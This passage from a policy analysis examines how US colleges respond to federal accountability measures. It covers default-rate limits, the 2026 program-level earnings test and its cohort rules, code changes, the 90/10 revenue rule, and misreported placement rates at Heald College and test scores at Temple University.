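The guide penalises attempts to evade sanctions only if one of the colleges was already under sanction before the change. The surviving college must also teach at substantially the same address as the sanctioned one and share owners or managers with it. A company that merges its campuses after North's second bad year avoids this penalty because North is not yet under sanction. The guide is stricter about splitting. If a branch becomes a separate college, its first three default rates still include all of its former parent's borrowers.

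Merging federal ID numbers helps only a company whose average default rate is below the 30% limit. In July 2012 the Senate's education committee (HELP) published figures for Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain with 49 such numbers. Of its borrowers who entered repayment in 2008, 36% defaulted within three years. A single number would have put the whole company over the limit, while with separate numbers 36 of the 49 were over it. For the 2009 cohort, the company's overall rate was 28.8%, after a campaign that relied heavily on forbearance. A single number would then have put the whole company under the limit, hiding the 25 numbers that were still above it. The committee's figures do not suggest that Corinthian merged its numbers.

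In 2012 the company put four campuses up for sale, three of them with default rates above 30%, and announced that it would close three others. Selling a campus moves its future defaults into the buyer's count. Closing one removes it entirely, and the committee accepted that closing campuses with poor results might benefit prospective students.

### Whom the earnings test counts

The earnings test applies to individual programmes instead of whole colleges, and uses graduates' pay instead of their loan defaults. The Department of Education (2026) published the final rule on 1 July 2026. According to NAICU's *Final Program-Level Accountability Regulations Released*, the first results are due in early 2027, and no programme can lose federal loans before the 2028–29 award year because it must first fail in two years out of three. The evidence on this test therefore covers the incentives it creates,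 but not yet how colleges respond to them.

The department takes the students who completed a programme in one award year, which runs from July to June, and filters them. It then calculates the remaining graduates' median earnings in the fourth tax year after completion. The first results use the 2025 earnings of people who finished in 2020–21.

Suppose 100 students leave a certificate programme in 2020–21, 60 of them with the certificate. Of these 60, 45 received federal aid. In 2025, five of the 45 are back in education and another four have no earnings. The programme's result is the median pay of the remaining 36.

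| Filter | Whom it removes | Likely effect on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Completers only | Students who left without the credential | Raises it |
| Federal aid recipients only | Students who paid without federal grants or loans | Lowers it, if they come from richer families and earn more |
| Not enrolled in the earnings year | Graduates who have gone back to studying | Raises it, if many work part-time |
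| No higher credential from the same college | For example, certificate holders who went on to a degree there | Lowers it, if they are the stronger students |
| Working | Graduates with no recorded earnings | Raises it |

These directions are inferred from who is left out of the count, not measured. The department also excludes graduates who have died, those whose loans were discharged for total and permanent disability, and those from prison education programmes.

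The first filter is the biggest departure from the default rate, which includes anyone who borrowed, whether or not they finished. The senators noted in their letter that many of the borrowers who could not repay had not completed their studies. The earnings test excludes these people, so a programme that most students abandon can pass if the few who finish earn enough. Publishing median earnings that include students who withdrew could expose this. The final rule requires a public website with median earnings for each programme, but it lets the department choose whether the figure covers only graduates or everyone who completed or withdrew.

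The test also leaves out graduates who aren't working, so it would not detect a programme whose graduates were out of work more often than people who never went to college. If 15 of the 40 eligible graduates in the example had no earnings, the median would be the pay of the 13th-lowest earner among the other 25. Counting the 15 as earning nothing would lower the median to about the pay of the 5th-lowest earner. The department applies the same filter to the comparison group, so the comparison of pay is fair among people who work.

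A college could also use the enrolment filter deliberately. The rule drops any graduate who was enrolled in another programme, at any eligible college, during the earnings year, and colleges know years in advance which year that will be. A college that kept in touch with its former students could offer the worst-paid ones a cheap evening course that year. If the six lowest earners among the 36 graduates above enrolled, the median would move up three places in the pay ranking. Enrolling would remove them from the earnings test altogether, whereas it would only postpone a loan default.

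For undergraduate programmes, the department compares the median with that of working people aged 25 to 34 who have only a high school diploma and live in the college's state. If fewer than half of the college's students come from that state, it uses the national figure. The comparison disadvantages programmes with young graduates. Liberal Arts Ledger's *Dear Theater Major*, an analysis by a teacher at Colorado College, points out that someone four years out of college may be compared with people who have 7 to 16 years of work experience.

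The final rule measures graduate programmes against the lowest of several median earnings figures for people with only a bachelor's degree. Where the census has too few people in the same state and field to give a reliable median, the rule sets that median at one dollar. One dollar then becomes the benchmark, and NAICU notes that this effectively exempts about 2,650 programmes.

Commenters wanted to leave out graduates who took jobs unrelated to their studies. The department refused, saying colleges might then steer students into particular careers to exclude them from the count. It also rejected a proposal to compare graduates' pay with what they earned before they enrolled. It said many students have no earlier earnings, and others often earned unusually little in the year or two beforehand.

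That second refusal is reasonable, but it lets a programme pass the test by admitting people who would have earned more than the comparison group anyway. The lift firm in the first chapter could similarly improve its record by turning away old lifts. A change in admissions takes years to affect the metric, however. The higher-education newsletter On EdTech calls admissions an "immediate and powerful" lever, but it also estimates that the students whose earnings determine a result will have entered the programme 6 to 10 years before the college sees it.

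Merging campuses may work here too. The rule treats everything a college teaches under the same federal number, subject code and credential level as one programme. A company with a weak cosmetology certificate at one college and a strong one at another could pool their graduates by merging the colleges under one number. The rule does not specify how past graduates are counted after a merger, but if the department carries them over, as it does with borrowers, the strong programme's graduates would count towards the weak one's results straight away.

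### The minimum of 30 graduates

The department judges a programme only if at least 30 graduates remain after the exclusions other than the filter for work. If one year has too few, it adds earlier years and then related subjects. It identifies subjects by the Classification of Instructional Programs, a federal list of six-digit codes. The first two digits give a broad field (45 is social sciences), the first four give a narrower one (45.06 is economics), and all six give a specific subject (45.0603 is econometrics and quantitative economics).

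For the first results, the final rule sets this order:

1. Graduates of 2020–21 with the same six-digit code.
2. Graduates of 2019–20 as well.
3. Graduates of 2018–19 and 2017–18 as well, added together.
4. Graduates from all four years in every programme at the college with the same four-digit code and level of credential.

The department stops as soon as it reaches 30 graduates. If the last step still gives fewer than 30, the programme gets no result. The department measures each year's graduates in their own fourth tax year and adjusts the amounts for inflation.

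The department's April 2026 proposal would have gone back one more year and then pooled all programmes with the same two-digit code. Commenters objected that the department could then judge a programme on the pay of graduates from quite different subjects, and it dropped both steps.

The change left far more programmes unmeasured but relatively few students, because most of the unmeasured programmes are very small. The Department of Education's *Aggregating Cohorts for Small Programs* (2026), a set of preliminary estimates from January, found that only 9% of programmes had more than 30 aided graduates in a single year. With the two-digit step, the department expected to cover 58% of programmes and 94% of aided graduates. The final rule stops earlier and, by the same estimates, would cover about 31% of programmes and 87% of aided graduates.

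A programme with no closely related programmes at its college stays exempt if it has no more than 29 countable graduates over four years, or about seven a year. The total number of graduates it can have depends on the share who receive federal aid. Liberal Arts Ledger looked at earlier federal data on the 100 top-ranked liberal arts colleges. In programmes large enough to appear in the data, the department could match earnings to 29% of graduates from the top ten colleges and 53% from those ranked 51 to 100. If those shares approximate the share of graduates who count, a programme at a top-ten college could produce about 24 graduates a year and remain exempt, compared with about 13 at a college ranked 51 to 100.

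Liberal Arts Ledger estimated that 27% of programmes at the top ten would be exempt, compared with 20% in the lower-ranked group. It used the earlier method, with five years of graduates and the two-digit step, which probably makes both estimates too low. It also assumed that a programme needs 30 graduates with matched earnings, which raises the estimates, because the final rule requires 30 eligible graduates but only 16 with earnings.

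The analysis examined the arts programmes at Colorado College, assuming that 41% of graduates could be matched. Fine arts had 26 matched graduates in five years, so the old method would have combined it with art history, which has the same four-digit code. Dance had two matched graduates in 2021, and no other programme had the same four-digit code, so the old method would have judged it on a pool of 32 graduates from all the arts. Under the final rule, dance would almost certainly get no result, and neither, probably, would the college's other small performing arts programmes.

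In a thought experiment, the author also imagines a dean who considers shrinking these programmes "just a touch" to keep them exempt. Under the final rule, the dean would often not need to. But a programme slightly above the threshold does have an incentive to shrink, because doing so could exempt it or improve its measured result. A weak programme with 32 countable graduates over four years is judged on its own. If it cuts the number to 28, the department adds the graduates of any related programme, who may be better paid.

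IHEP, a higher-education research group, cited evidence in its comment on the proposal that this shelter could be substantial (IHEP, 2026). Among undergraduate certificate programmes that combine at least two subjects under one four-digit code, 70% had a gap of at least $10,000 a year between the lowest-paid and highest-paid subjects. IHEP asked the department to pool graduates across years but never across subjects. The department estimated in January that pooling years alone would cover 84% of aided graduates, and that adding the four-digit step would raise this only to about 88%. It kept the step because it reads the law as requiring it.

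A higher minimum cohort size would make the median more stable but exempt more programmes from the test. The department rejected a minimum of 100 because it would have cut the number of programmes tested by more than half.

The requirement for 16 graduates with earnings means that a programme can go unassessed because too few of its graduates found work. If only 15 of a programme's 30 eligible graduates work, the department cannot use their median. It may enlarge the cohort to get a reliable figure, but if that fails, the programme receives no result.

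Colleges can also reduce the count by replacing federal aid with their own money. Williams College, for example, stopped including loans in its aid packages in 2022, and several other rich colleges have similar policies. These policies make a programme more likely to be exempt, but they are not evasion, because they save students from debt and are older than the test. Students who receive federal grants still count.

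Cutting enrolment now will not help a college with the results due in 2027 or 2028, because those results cover people who have already graduated. The department says that the 2030 earnings of people who finished in 2025–26 will first appear in early 2032. If a programme fails once and then falls below 30 graduates, it keeps its single failure without adding a second, because a year without a result leaves its status unchanged. But a college that wants to escape quickly has to rely on how the rule classifies the programme.

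### Changing a programme's code

A college normally chooses the six-digit code for its own programme, although the department can assign a different one. The college therefore has some control over which graduates the department counts together.

The previous regulations had a definition of "substantially similar program". The final rule deletes it and relies on a mechanical test. After a failing programme loses its loans, or the college withdraws it voluntarily, the college must wait two years before it can offer federal loans for that programme again. During that time it also cannot offer them for any programme that meets all three of these conditions:

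- it leads to the same level of credential;
- it has the same four-digit code;
- it shares at least one occupation with the failed programme in a federal table that links subjects to jobs.

The pooling rule covers a case that the bar does not. Suppose a certificate programme fails once and the college, expecting a second failure, opens a new programme whose six-digit code starts with the same four digits. The bar does not yet apply, because the old programme is still running. But the new programme has no graduates of its own, so the department judges it on the old programme's graduates. Commenters complained that a new programme could lose its loans before anyone had completed it. The department answered that its concern about a college opening a programme so close to a failing one was justified.

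The table sets out what happens to different kinds of replacement after the original certificate has lost its loans.

| Replacement | Barred for two years? | Can the old graduates' pay count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same code and level, new name | Yes | Yes |
| New six-digit code, same four digits, shared occupation | Yes | Yes, until it has 30 graduates of its own |
| New six-digit code, same four digits, no shared occupation | No | Yes, until it has 30 graduates of its own |
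| Different four-digit code | No | No |
| Same subject, but a degree instead of a certificate | No | No |
| Same programme at a sister college with another federal number | No, on the rule's wording | No |

A new name therefore achieves nothing, and a small change of code achieves little. The larger changes in the last three rows escape both rules. They are also more natural to try, because about 83% of four-digit codes contain only one six-digit code, so any new code in those subjects has to start with a different four digits.

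An accreditor or a state agency would still have to approve the new programme, and the department can correct a code that does not fit what the college teaches. That correction depends on somebody comparing the courses, which the mechanical test was supposed to make unnecessary. The old definition might have caught more of these cases, or it might just have produced more arguments about what counts as similar.

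Turning a certificate into a degree is harder to judge. It is an improvement if the extra year teaches skills that employers pay for. But if the college only adds general classes to the same course, students borrow more for the same job, and the programme's earlier results no longer count against it. The department would get its first result for the degree more than five years after the first students finished.

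One commenter asked for an exemption where a college had closed a programme to new students and replaced it with a successor under the same code, so that the old programme's graduates would not count against the new one. The department refused, saying that colleges could exploit the exemption to avoid accountability. The refusal prevents this, but it also means that colleges that have really rebuilt a bad programme will be judged for years on the old programme's graduates.

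On EdTech predicts that colleges will react to the first results defensively, by restricting access or changing their mix of programmes, because real improvements will take too long to appear in the figures. A college that closed a programme during 2026 did so before any official results existed, and the closure alone does not show whether the college was dropping a weak programme, preparing to relabel one, or responding to falling demand. IHEP cites department figures for December 2025 to March 2026, when the federal aid form began to warn applicants about colleges whose graduates had low earnings. About a quarter of applicants who saw a warning replaced that college with another.

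The programme a college opens next is better evidence of why it closed the old one. The closure was evasion if the college teaches much the same course to similar students under a distant code, and real if it stops teaching the subject or the replacement leads to better-paid work. The final rule lets colleges commit themselves in advance. After a programme first fails, a college can keep federal loans for its current students for up to three years if it admits no new ones, closes the programme in an orderly way, and agrees not to start any programme with the same four-digit code for two years after the closure, whatever the credential or the occupations. This stops the college from replacing a certificate with a degree under the same code, but not from moving to a different four-digit code.

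## Thresholds and what happens near the pass mark

A college gains most from delaying a default or changing a programme's code when its result is close to a pass mark. Suppose a college has 1,000 borrowers in a cohort and 305 of them will default within the measurement window. If it keeps six of those defaults out of the count, its default rate falls from 30.5% to 29.9%, and the year no longer counts towards losing federal aid. A college with 200 or 360 defaults could also keep six out of the count, but its penalty would not change. This is a threshold cliff, a pass mark at which a tiny change in the metric brings a large change in the consequences. It concentrates effort at colleges near the pass mark, and on the borrowers whose defaults are easiest to prevent or postpone. A penalty that grew with each default, which a later chapter discusses, would give all three colleges some reason to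 act.

Rules that look at several years also make some years more important than others. Under the 30% limit on default rates, one year at 29.9% restarts the three-year count, so a college whose rates repeatedly went 35%, 35%, 29.9% would never lose its aid. A college that breaks that limit three years in a row loses both federal loans and Pell Grants, the main federal grants for poorer students, whereas a college with a single year above 40% loses only its loans. The earnings test is stricter about repeated failure. A programme loses its loans if it fails in any two years out of three, even with a pass in between, though it could still fail every third year indefinitely without losing them.

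The penalty is large enough to be worth avoiding. *Integrity versus Access* (Darolia, 2012, preliminary draft) compared colleges just above and just below the default limits of the 1990s. Losing aid cut a college's total enrolment by about 15% and its intake of new students by about 25%.

### Sanctions and appeals

In fiscal year 1994, 1,028 colleges faced sanctions for high default rates. In 2017 only 10 did, and that count overstates the penalties because it is taken before appeals. In 2016, according to unpublished results obtained by GAO, the Education Department named 10 colleges, nine appealed, and eight won. The two that lost their aid accounted for 67 of the nearly 590,000 borrowers whose defaults counted in that year's rates, or about one in 8,800.

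Some successful appeals corrected mistakes. A college could show that a servicer had mishandled loans, or that its official rate left out corrections the department had already accepted. Another kind of appeal works more like an exemption. A college with many low-income students can keep its aid despite a high default rate if enough of them graduate or find jobs. The department used to announce how many colleges faced sanctions but not how many avoided them. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to publish more information.

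The fall in sanctions from 1,028 to 10 does not prove evasion. Brookings (2019) credits the rules of the early 1990s with cutting off low-quality colleges and driving the default rate on student loans from 37% in 1990 to 12% by 1999. Department officials also credited the removal of the worst colleges, along with their own work with the rest. Removing the worst colleges leaves fewer to sanction later. But the changes in timing described earlier also lowered the rates, and long forbearance later kept some colleges under the limit. The number of sanctions alone does not show how much each cause contributed.

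The limits may soon matter again. AEI's *Over 1,000 Colleges Could Lose Access to Federal Student Aid* used the department's figures for May 2025, which put the nonpayment rate above 30% at 1,113 colleges and between 25% and 29% at another 656. Far fewer may fail the official test, because colleges can still arrange forbearance for borrowers who are behind on payments.

### Looking for bunching

If colleges could control their default rates precisely, many would have rates just below a limit and few would have rates just above it. England's ambulance records showed this pattern at 8 minutes. Darolia looked for it in colleges' official default rates from 1990 to 1999, when the limits were mostly 25% for three years and 40% for one, and did not find it. Somewhat more colleges had rates just above each limit than just below it. Rates did not bunch below 25% even among colleges that had already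 exceeded it twice, which had the strongest motive to get under it.

Darolia attributes this to colleges having little control over former students and learning the results late. An ambulance crew could write down a response time of 7:59 after the event, but a college that admits different students this year must wait several years for its default rate to change.

This null result is evidence that colleges did not precisely control their rates, but it does not rule out evasion. A college that uses forbearance to lower its rate from 33% to 24% does not create a spike at 29%, and if many colleges do this, the whole distribution shifts. The data also predate the three-year window and the consultants whom GAO studied. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of today's 30% limit.

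### The 90/10 rule

A for-profit college has much finer control over where its revenue comes from, and it calculates the result from its own accounts. Under the 90/10 rule, it may take no more than 90% of its tuition and fee revenue from federal sources. Congress set the limit at 85% in 1992 and relaxed it to 90% in 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *The 90/10 Rule Under HEA Title IV* (2021) describes the reasoning that if a college is good enough, someone other than the government should be willing to pay part of the cost. Opponents reply that the rule measures how poor a college's students are. GAO found in 1997 that for-profit colleges that relied more on federal aid tended to have lower completion and job placement rates and more defaults, so the revenue share is some evidence of quality.

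In 2011–12, 441 for-profit colleges took between 85% and 90% of their revenue from federal student aid, and only 29 took more than 90%. These bands are too wide to test properly for bunching, but such a steep drop is hard to explain unless colleges were managing the figure. Since 2008 a college has lost its aid only after exceeding the 90% limit two years in a row, and just eight did so in the decade to 2017–18. Ward (2019), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of For-Profit College Regulation*, found strong evidence that colleges that exceeded the limit were more likely to close, but little evidence that they raised tuition in response.

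The best-known way to stay under 90% was to recruit veterans and soldiers. The rule originally limited only student aid under Title IV. Veterans' benefits under the GI Bill and tuition assistance from the Defense Department counted towards the other 10%, although they too are federal money. For example, a college with $18 million in federal student aid and $2 million from students' own pockets is exactly at the limit. If it recruits veterans who bring $1 million in GI Bill benefits, it can accept another $9 million in student aid and still report 90%. Taxpayers then provide $28 million of its $30 million. The PEER Center, a research group at American University, also describes the loophole as allowing nine dollars of extra aid for each dollar of veterans' benefits. The loophole became more valuable when a more generous GI Bill took effect in 2009, and several later reports described for-profit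 colleges using misleading marketing to enrol veterans.

Companies also grouped their campuses, as they could for default rates. *Unbundling For-Profit Higher Education* (Davis, 2023) quotes a 2009 email in which an executive at Herzing University proposed pairing its Toledo campus with Omaha to keep Minneapolis in reserve for Akron. ITT Tech divided 43 campuses into 22 groups, one of which combined campuses in Washington, Kansas and North Carolina. When Davis estimated each campus's share separately, the number of one-year violations doubled, but the number of two-year violations did not change. He also estimates that the extra year of grace introduced in 2008 brought for-profit colleges about $900 million more in federal aid, or around 4.5%. That estimate depends on a model of how the companies group their campuses.

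At least one college, Prospect College, went further by counting its own payments to students as revenue, according to *In Bid to Deter Misconduct, U.S. Releases New Data*, a news article reposted by CAPPS, an association of private colleges. The department called this an illegal scheme and recalculated the figures, which put the college above 90% in every year from 2019 to 2021.

In 2021 Congress extended the limit to all federal education money, starting with fiscal years that began in 2023. Veterans' benefits now count towards the 90%, so colleges no longer have this reason to recruit veterans. Opponents had warned that some colleges might close or discourage veterans from enrolling.

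Since 2008, colleges have been able to fill the other 10% with fees from certain courses that do not qualify for federal aid. As the Congressional Research Service points out, a college can therefore fund its main programmes entirely from federal aid if it earns the remaining 10% elsewhere. This weakens the market test, because customers may be paying for different courses from the ones federal aid funds. In 2022 the department said that colleges could not count fees from such courses if they taught them online, because the risk of abuse outweighed the benefits.

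The department reversed this in July 2025. The Department of Education's *Classification of Revenue Under Title IV* (2025) argues that the restriction was not binding because it appeared only in the introduction to the 2022 regulation, and that Congress had listed which courses count without mentioning online teaching. Colleges may recalculate their results for past years. In March 2026, the department added that colleges may count qualifying courses taught by contractors and adjunct staff, according to Cooley's *Department of Education Updates 90/10 Guidance* (2026). The legal argument about the 2022 text is plausible, but critics, including Republic Report in *Trump Team Weakens Bipartisan Law That Protects Students and Veterans* (2025), object that the change makes it easier for colleges to evade the rule's protections.

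There is little evidence yet of how colleges replaced the military money. The Department of Education's report for 2022–23 named five colleges above 90%, none for the second year in a row, but it covers fiscal years that began before the change. Later results may be slow to appear. *U.S. Department of Education's Oversight and Reporting*, by the department's Office of Inspector General, found that the department had sent its 90/10 figures to Congress late in all five years reviewed.

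### Failing by chance

A programme can also cross a pass mark by luck. The earnings test can rest on as few as 30 graduates, and even if the teaching never changes, one year's 30 will earn more or less than another's. Suppose that graduates' earnings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $18,000. The standard error of the median, which measures how far it typically strays from its long-run value, is then approximately:

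1.253 × $18,000 ÷ √30 ≈ $4,100

A programme whose long-run median is $3,000 above the pass mark is 0.73 standard errors above it, so it will fail in about 23% of years. If the years are independent, its chance of failing at least two out of three is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p is the chance of failing in any one year. This is just under 14%.

| Graduates with earnings | Standard error | Fails in a single year | Fails two years in three |
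|---|---|---|---|
| 16, the fewest the department accepts | $5,600 | 30% | 21% |
| 30 | $4,100 | 23% | 14% |
| 100 | $2,300 | 9% | 2% |

The department repeats the test every year, so the risk accumulates. On the same assumptions, a programme with 30 graduates a year would have nearly an even chance of losing its loans within ten years, despite being $3,000 above the line throughout.

The assumption of independence also fails for small programmes. A programme with eight graduates a year needs four years of graduates to reach 30. The following year, the department drops the oldest eight and adds eight new ones, so 24 of the 32 people are the same, with the same recorded earnings adjusted for inflation. A low-paid group can therefore lower several results in a row. With that much overlap, the chance of failing two tests out of three rises to about one in five, hardly less than the chance of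 failing one. The requirement of a second failure, meant to protect programmes from bad luck, therefore does little for those that need it most. Conversely, a small programme that is really $3,000 below the line has about a one-in-five chance of keeping its loans.

Because a small programme's results vary by chance, a slight improvement near the pass mark makes passing more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If a 30-graduate programme's true median earnings are exactly at the pass mark, raising them by $1,000 increases the chance of passing this year from 50% to about 60%. Chance also makes evasion harder to detect, because a small programme that fails one year and passes the next may have changed nothing.

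### Moving the line

Colleges near a pass mark can also ask the government to change the rule. After receiving more than 9,900 comments on its proposed earnings test, the department made two changes that help programmes likely to fail.

The first delays the penalties for 20 fields in which most workers receive tips. McGuireWoods' *Department of Education's Final Earnings Accountability Rule for Higher Ed Institutions* (2026) lists the fields, which include cosmetology, barbering, massage therapy, bartending and casino dealing. Many colleges argued that graduates in these fields earn more than they report to the tax authorities. A new tax deduction for tips gives workers less reason to hide them. The deduction already applies to the 2025 tax year, but the department dates it from 2026, so it decided not to pass or fail these programmes on earnings from 2025 or before. Most will wait one year,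 but a small programme that needs several years of graduates could wait up to four. In the meantime, the department will publish their earnings.

Cosmetology schools had asked for a more generous concession, an upward adjustment to their graduates' recorded pay. The Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026) explains why the department refused. One study put unreported tips at around 8% of income, and adding 8% to recorded pay would have lowered the failure rate of cosmetology programmes by only 8 or 9 percentage points. The department also expected that, without a delay, many of these programmes would appeal and slow down other programmes' cases.

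That calculation also weakens the case for the delay. If unreported tips would change the result for fewer than one in ten cosmetology programmes, most of the failing ones would still fail with accurate data. Yet about 77% of cosmetology programmes qualify for the delay. TICAS's *Department of Education's Final Regulation Weakens Minimum Earnings Standard* (2026) cites a PEER Center analysis which found that 39% of all aided students in failing programmes are in the 20 fields. For-profit colleges run 79% of the programmes in those fields. The delay does have an end date, though, and the department says it will apply the test to these programmes even if the tax deduction expires after 2028 as planned.

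The second change lets a college give up loans and keep grants. The 2025 law takes only federal loans away from a failing programme, but the Department of Education added another threshold. Programmes that have lost their loans also lose Pell Grants if, in two years out of three, they account for more than half of the college's aid recipients or more than half of its aid money. Under the final rule, a college can avoid this by withdrawing a programme from federal loans for at least five years. The department's *Trump Administration Implements Accountability Provisions of the Working Families Tax Cuts Act* (2026) says that colleges may do so only after the programme's first failure and before its second.

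The department said commenters had persuaded it that a programme without loans should not lose its grants over low earnings. Colleges had also objected on legal grounds. The American Council on Education (ACE), an association of colleges, argues in *ED Finalizes Rule Tying Federal Aid to Graduate Earnings* (2026) that Congress wrote the test only for loans. ACE also reports the department's estimate that the option will protect grants in roughly 600 religiously affiliated programmes, whose graduates may have chosen low-paid work for reasons other than money. Hermes, writing for the community colleges' association in *ED releases final accountability rule*, expects the option to "greatly limit, if not eliminate" the loss of grants.

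TICAS objects for the same reason, citing the department's estimate that the change will let programmes keep $10 billion in Pell Grants that they would otherwise have lost. IHEP's *How ED's Final Accountability and Transparency Rule Will Help Students* (2026) adds that students can receive only a limited amount of Pell funding in their lifetime and may use it up on a programme that leaves them worse off. The option protects students from taking on federal debt for such a programme. But it lets the programme keep its grants even if its graduates earn no more than before, and students who still need to borrow may turn to private lenders.

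Chance affects this choice too. Suppose a college has a single programme with 30 graduates a year and a true median $3,000 above the line. If it fails once by bad luck, it has about a 41% chance of failing again in the next two years, assuming the years are independent. The college does not know its true median, and before the next result it must decide whether to give up loans for five years or risk eventually losing its grants as well.

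## Who holds the records: job placement claims and tax data

The government keeps its own records of federal loans, so a college can lower its default rate only by changing what its borrowers do or how the department groups them. A college has much more freedom with its job placement rate, the share of graduates who find work in the field they studied, because that figure usually comes from its own career office.

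To check a college's job placement rate, an outsider needs two lists. The numerator requires a list of the jobs that the college counted, with each graduate's employer and dates of work. The denominator requires a list of everyone who graduated, including the people whom the college left out. With only the first list, an outsider could confirm every job with the employers but could not tell if the college had left out half the class.

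A regulator can get job placement figures from the college, from a survey the college runs, or from records a third party keeps for another purpose, such as collecting tax. Tax records are the hardest of these to falsify, but the regulator still needs someone to identify the graduates.

### Placement rates at Heald College

Corinthian Colleges, the chain whose default rates were close to the 30% limit, also owned Heald College. Heald had 12 campuses, mostly in California (AACRAO, *Corinthian Dismantling Continues*, 2015). In April 2015 the U.S. Department of Education (2015) announced a fine of about $30 million for 947 misstated placement rates that Heald had given to students, its accreditors and the department. Federal rules required Heald to disclose these rates, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2015). The rules set no general minimum placement rate, although some accreditors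 of career colleges do.

Heald loosely defined what counted as a job in a graduate's field. One campus counted a 2011 accounting graduate as placed because she worked at Taco Bell, where she had started in June 2006. Another counted a business graduate for seasonal work at Macy's that, the student said, had ended before graduation. Among the 2012 graduates whom Heald reported as placed in their field, more than a third had started their jobs before 2012, and more than a quarter before 2011. An earlier start date doesn't prove that a placement claim was false, since some people study to get promoted. But when the department interviewed some of these graduates, they said that their jobs were unrelated to their studies and that the Heald credential had not helped them advance.

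Heald also paid temporary agencies to hire its graduates for work on its own campuses, such as moving computers and organising cables. It counted these graduates as placed in their field, though some of the jobs lasted only two days.

The placement rate also depended on which graduates were counted. A medical assisting programme with 89 graduates advertised a rate of 100% by counting only the 51 who had jobs and classifying the other 38 as unavailable for employment. The rate for the whole class was 57%. Some of the 38 may really have been unavailable because they were ill or had gone on to further study. If half were, the fair rate would be 51 out of 70, or 73%. A criminal justice programme that also claimed 100% had excluded almost 60% of its graduates. Some of Heald's disclosures did not mention the exclusions, so a prospective student could not have made even this rough correction.

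The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had already sued Corinthian in September 2014 over its three college brands. The CFPB (2014) alleged that Corinthian's schools had invented employers, paid real ones to hire graduates temporarily, and counted a job as a "career" if it lasted one day with the promise of a second. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray* attributes the fake employers to one school and the payments to another. Colorlines' *Federal Regulators Sue Corinthian Colleges for Predatory Student Loans* quotes a further allegation about the denominator of the placement rate, that staff searched graduates' names online for signs that they were in prison and classified them as unavailable for work even if the prisoner was someone else.

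This evidence varies in strength. The department reached its findings on Heald after reviewing the college's data, and Corinthian disputed them. The bureau's claims were allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. consumer bureau sues Corinthian, alleging predatory lending* (2014) reports that the fake employers allegedly raised one campus's claimed rates by as much as 37%, and that a company representative called them "isolated incidents" that Corinthian had itself reported to regulators. CFPB's *Corinthian Colleges, Inc. d/b/a Everest College, WyoTech, and Heald College* reports that a court later held Corinthian liable for more than $530 million. The court ruled by default, so no trial tested the bureau's evidence.

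### How the department found the misstatements

Nobody could have found the Taco Bell job from the published rate. Concerns about Corinthian's placement rates reached the department in January 2014, and it asked the company for the underlying data. According to the bureau's complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, the department put Corinthian under heightened oversight after the company failed to supply satisfactory information. In June 2014 the department delayed the company's access to student aid. This gave it strong leverage to get the files, because the company could not run for long without that money.

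The files included each graduate's job start date. A computer can easily find start dates that fall before graduation, and an interview can then establish whether the job was related to the course. The department needed Corinthian's own records to do this, so a college that had recorded false start dates would have been harder to catch. Detecting fake employers requires a different check, such as a telephone call or a search of business registers.

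Students found out late that Heald's job placement rates were misleading. Heald published these rates at various times between 2010 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Attestation for Certain Heald College Students*, a form for students seeking loan cancellation. Less than two weeks after the department announced the fine, Corinthian closed its remaining 28 campuses, displacing about 16,000 students (KQED's *Corinthian Colleges Shut Down in Wake of Federal Penalties*).

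### Test scores at Temple University

Temple University's Fox School of Business misreported the denominator of an average test score to a magazine ranking, not to a regulator. U.S. News & World Report ranked online MBA programmes partly by new students' average score on the GMAT, an admissions test. It marked a programme down if fewer than three-quarters of new students had submitted scores, because an average from a few students is a poor guide to the whole class. For the ranking published in January 2018, Fox reported that all 255 new students had submitted scores, when only 50 (20%) had.

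Even a correct average would therefore have misled readers, because they would have thought it described five times as many people as it did. The programme had ranked first for four years in a row. The school told U.S. News about the error later that month, and the publisher withdrew the ranking. An outside law firm hired by the university found that the misreporting had been deliberate.

Prosecutors charged the former dean, Moshe Porat, and two colleagues. The colleagues pleaded guilty, and in November 2021 a federal jury convicted Porat of conspiracy and wire fraud. A judge later sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. The prosecutors relied on ordinary fraud law rather than an accountability rule, arguing that the false figures had helped the school take money from students and donors. U.S. News had relied on the data the school sent. The organisation that runs the GMAT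 knew who had taken the test, and the university knew who had enrolled, but nobody outside the school had compared the two lists.

### When a college surveys its own graduates

A college decides how hard to look for each graduate it surveys, even though a survey looks more independent than a career office's files because the graduates supply the answers. In the following example, a programme has 60 graduates, of whom 20 earn $20,000 a year, 20 earn $30,000 and 20 earn $40,000, and everyone who replies tells the truth.

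| Who replies | Earning $20,000 | Earning $30,000 | Earning $40,000 | Response rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% | $30,000 |
| Better-paid graduates reply more readily | 4 | 8 | 16 | 47% | $40,000 |
| 30% of each group | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30% | $30,000 |
| The same 18, plus eight of the best-paid after reminders | 6 | 6 | 14 | 43% | $40,000 |

If the pass mark were $33,000, the programme would fail on complete records but pass on either of the two biased surveys. Better-paid graduates may reply more readily even without reminders, because people like to report good news. The last row shows evasion if the college chose whom to remind. That survey also has a higher response rate than the accurate one above it, so a low minimum response rate would favour the worse survey.

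A high minimum response rate limits how much missing replies can inflate the reported median salary. Suppose that 80 of 100 graduates reply and the 20 who don't are the lowest paid. The true median is then at about the 30th-lowest of the 80 reported salaries. If only 50 reply, the survey alone cannot rule out that the other 50 all earn less than anyone who replied, in which case the true median is no higher than the lowest reported salary.

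The US gainful employment rule of 2014 compared the typical loan payments of a career programme's graduates with their earnings, which the Department of Education took from the Social Security Administration. A programme with a bad result could appeal using earnings figures from a state database or from the college's own survey. The survey had to meet standards from the department's statistics centre, and an independent auditor had to vouch for it. The appeal was meant for programmes whose graduates earned more than the official records showed. Cosmetology schools said this was true of their graduates because of unreported tips.

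The cosmetology schools' association sued over the conditions. In June 2017 a federal judge ruled that the department could not hold the association's members to its requirements on how many graduates the alternative data had to cover, and the department then relaxed the conditions for all colleges. Colleges submitted surveys in 2018. The department repealed the whole rule in 2019, before any programme had lost aid under it, and the 2023 version did not restore the survey appeal.

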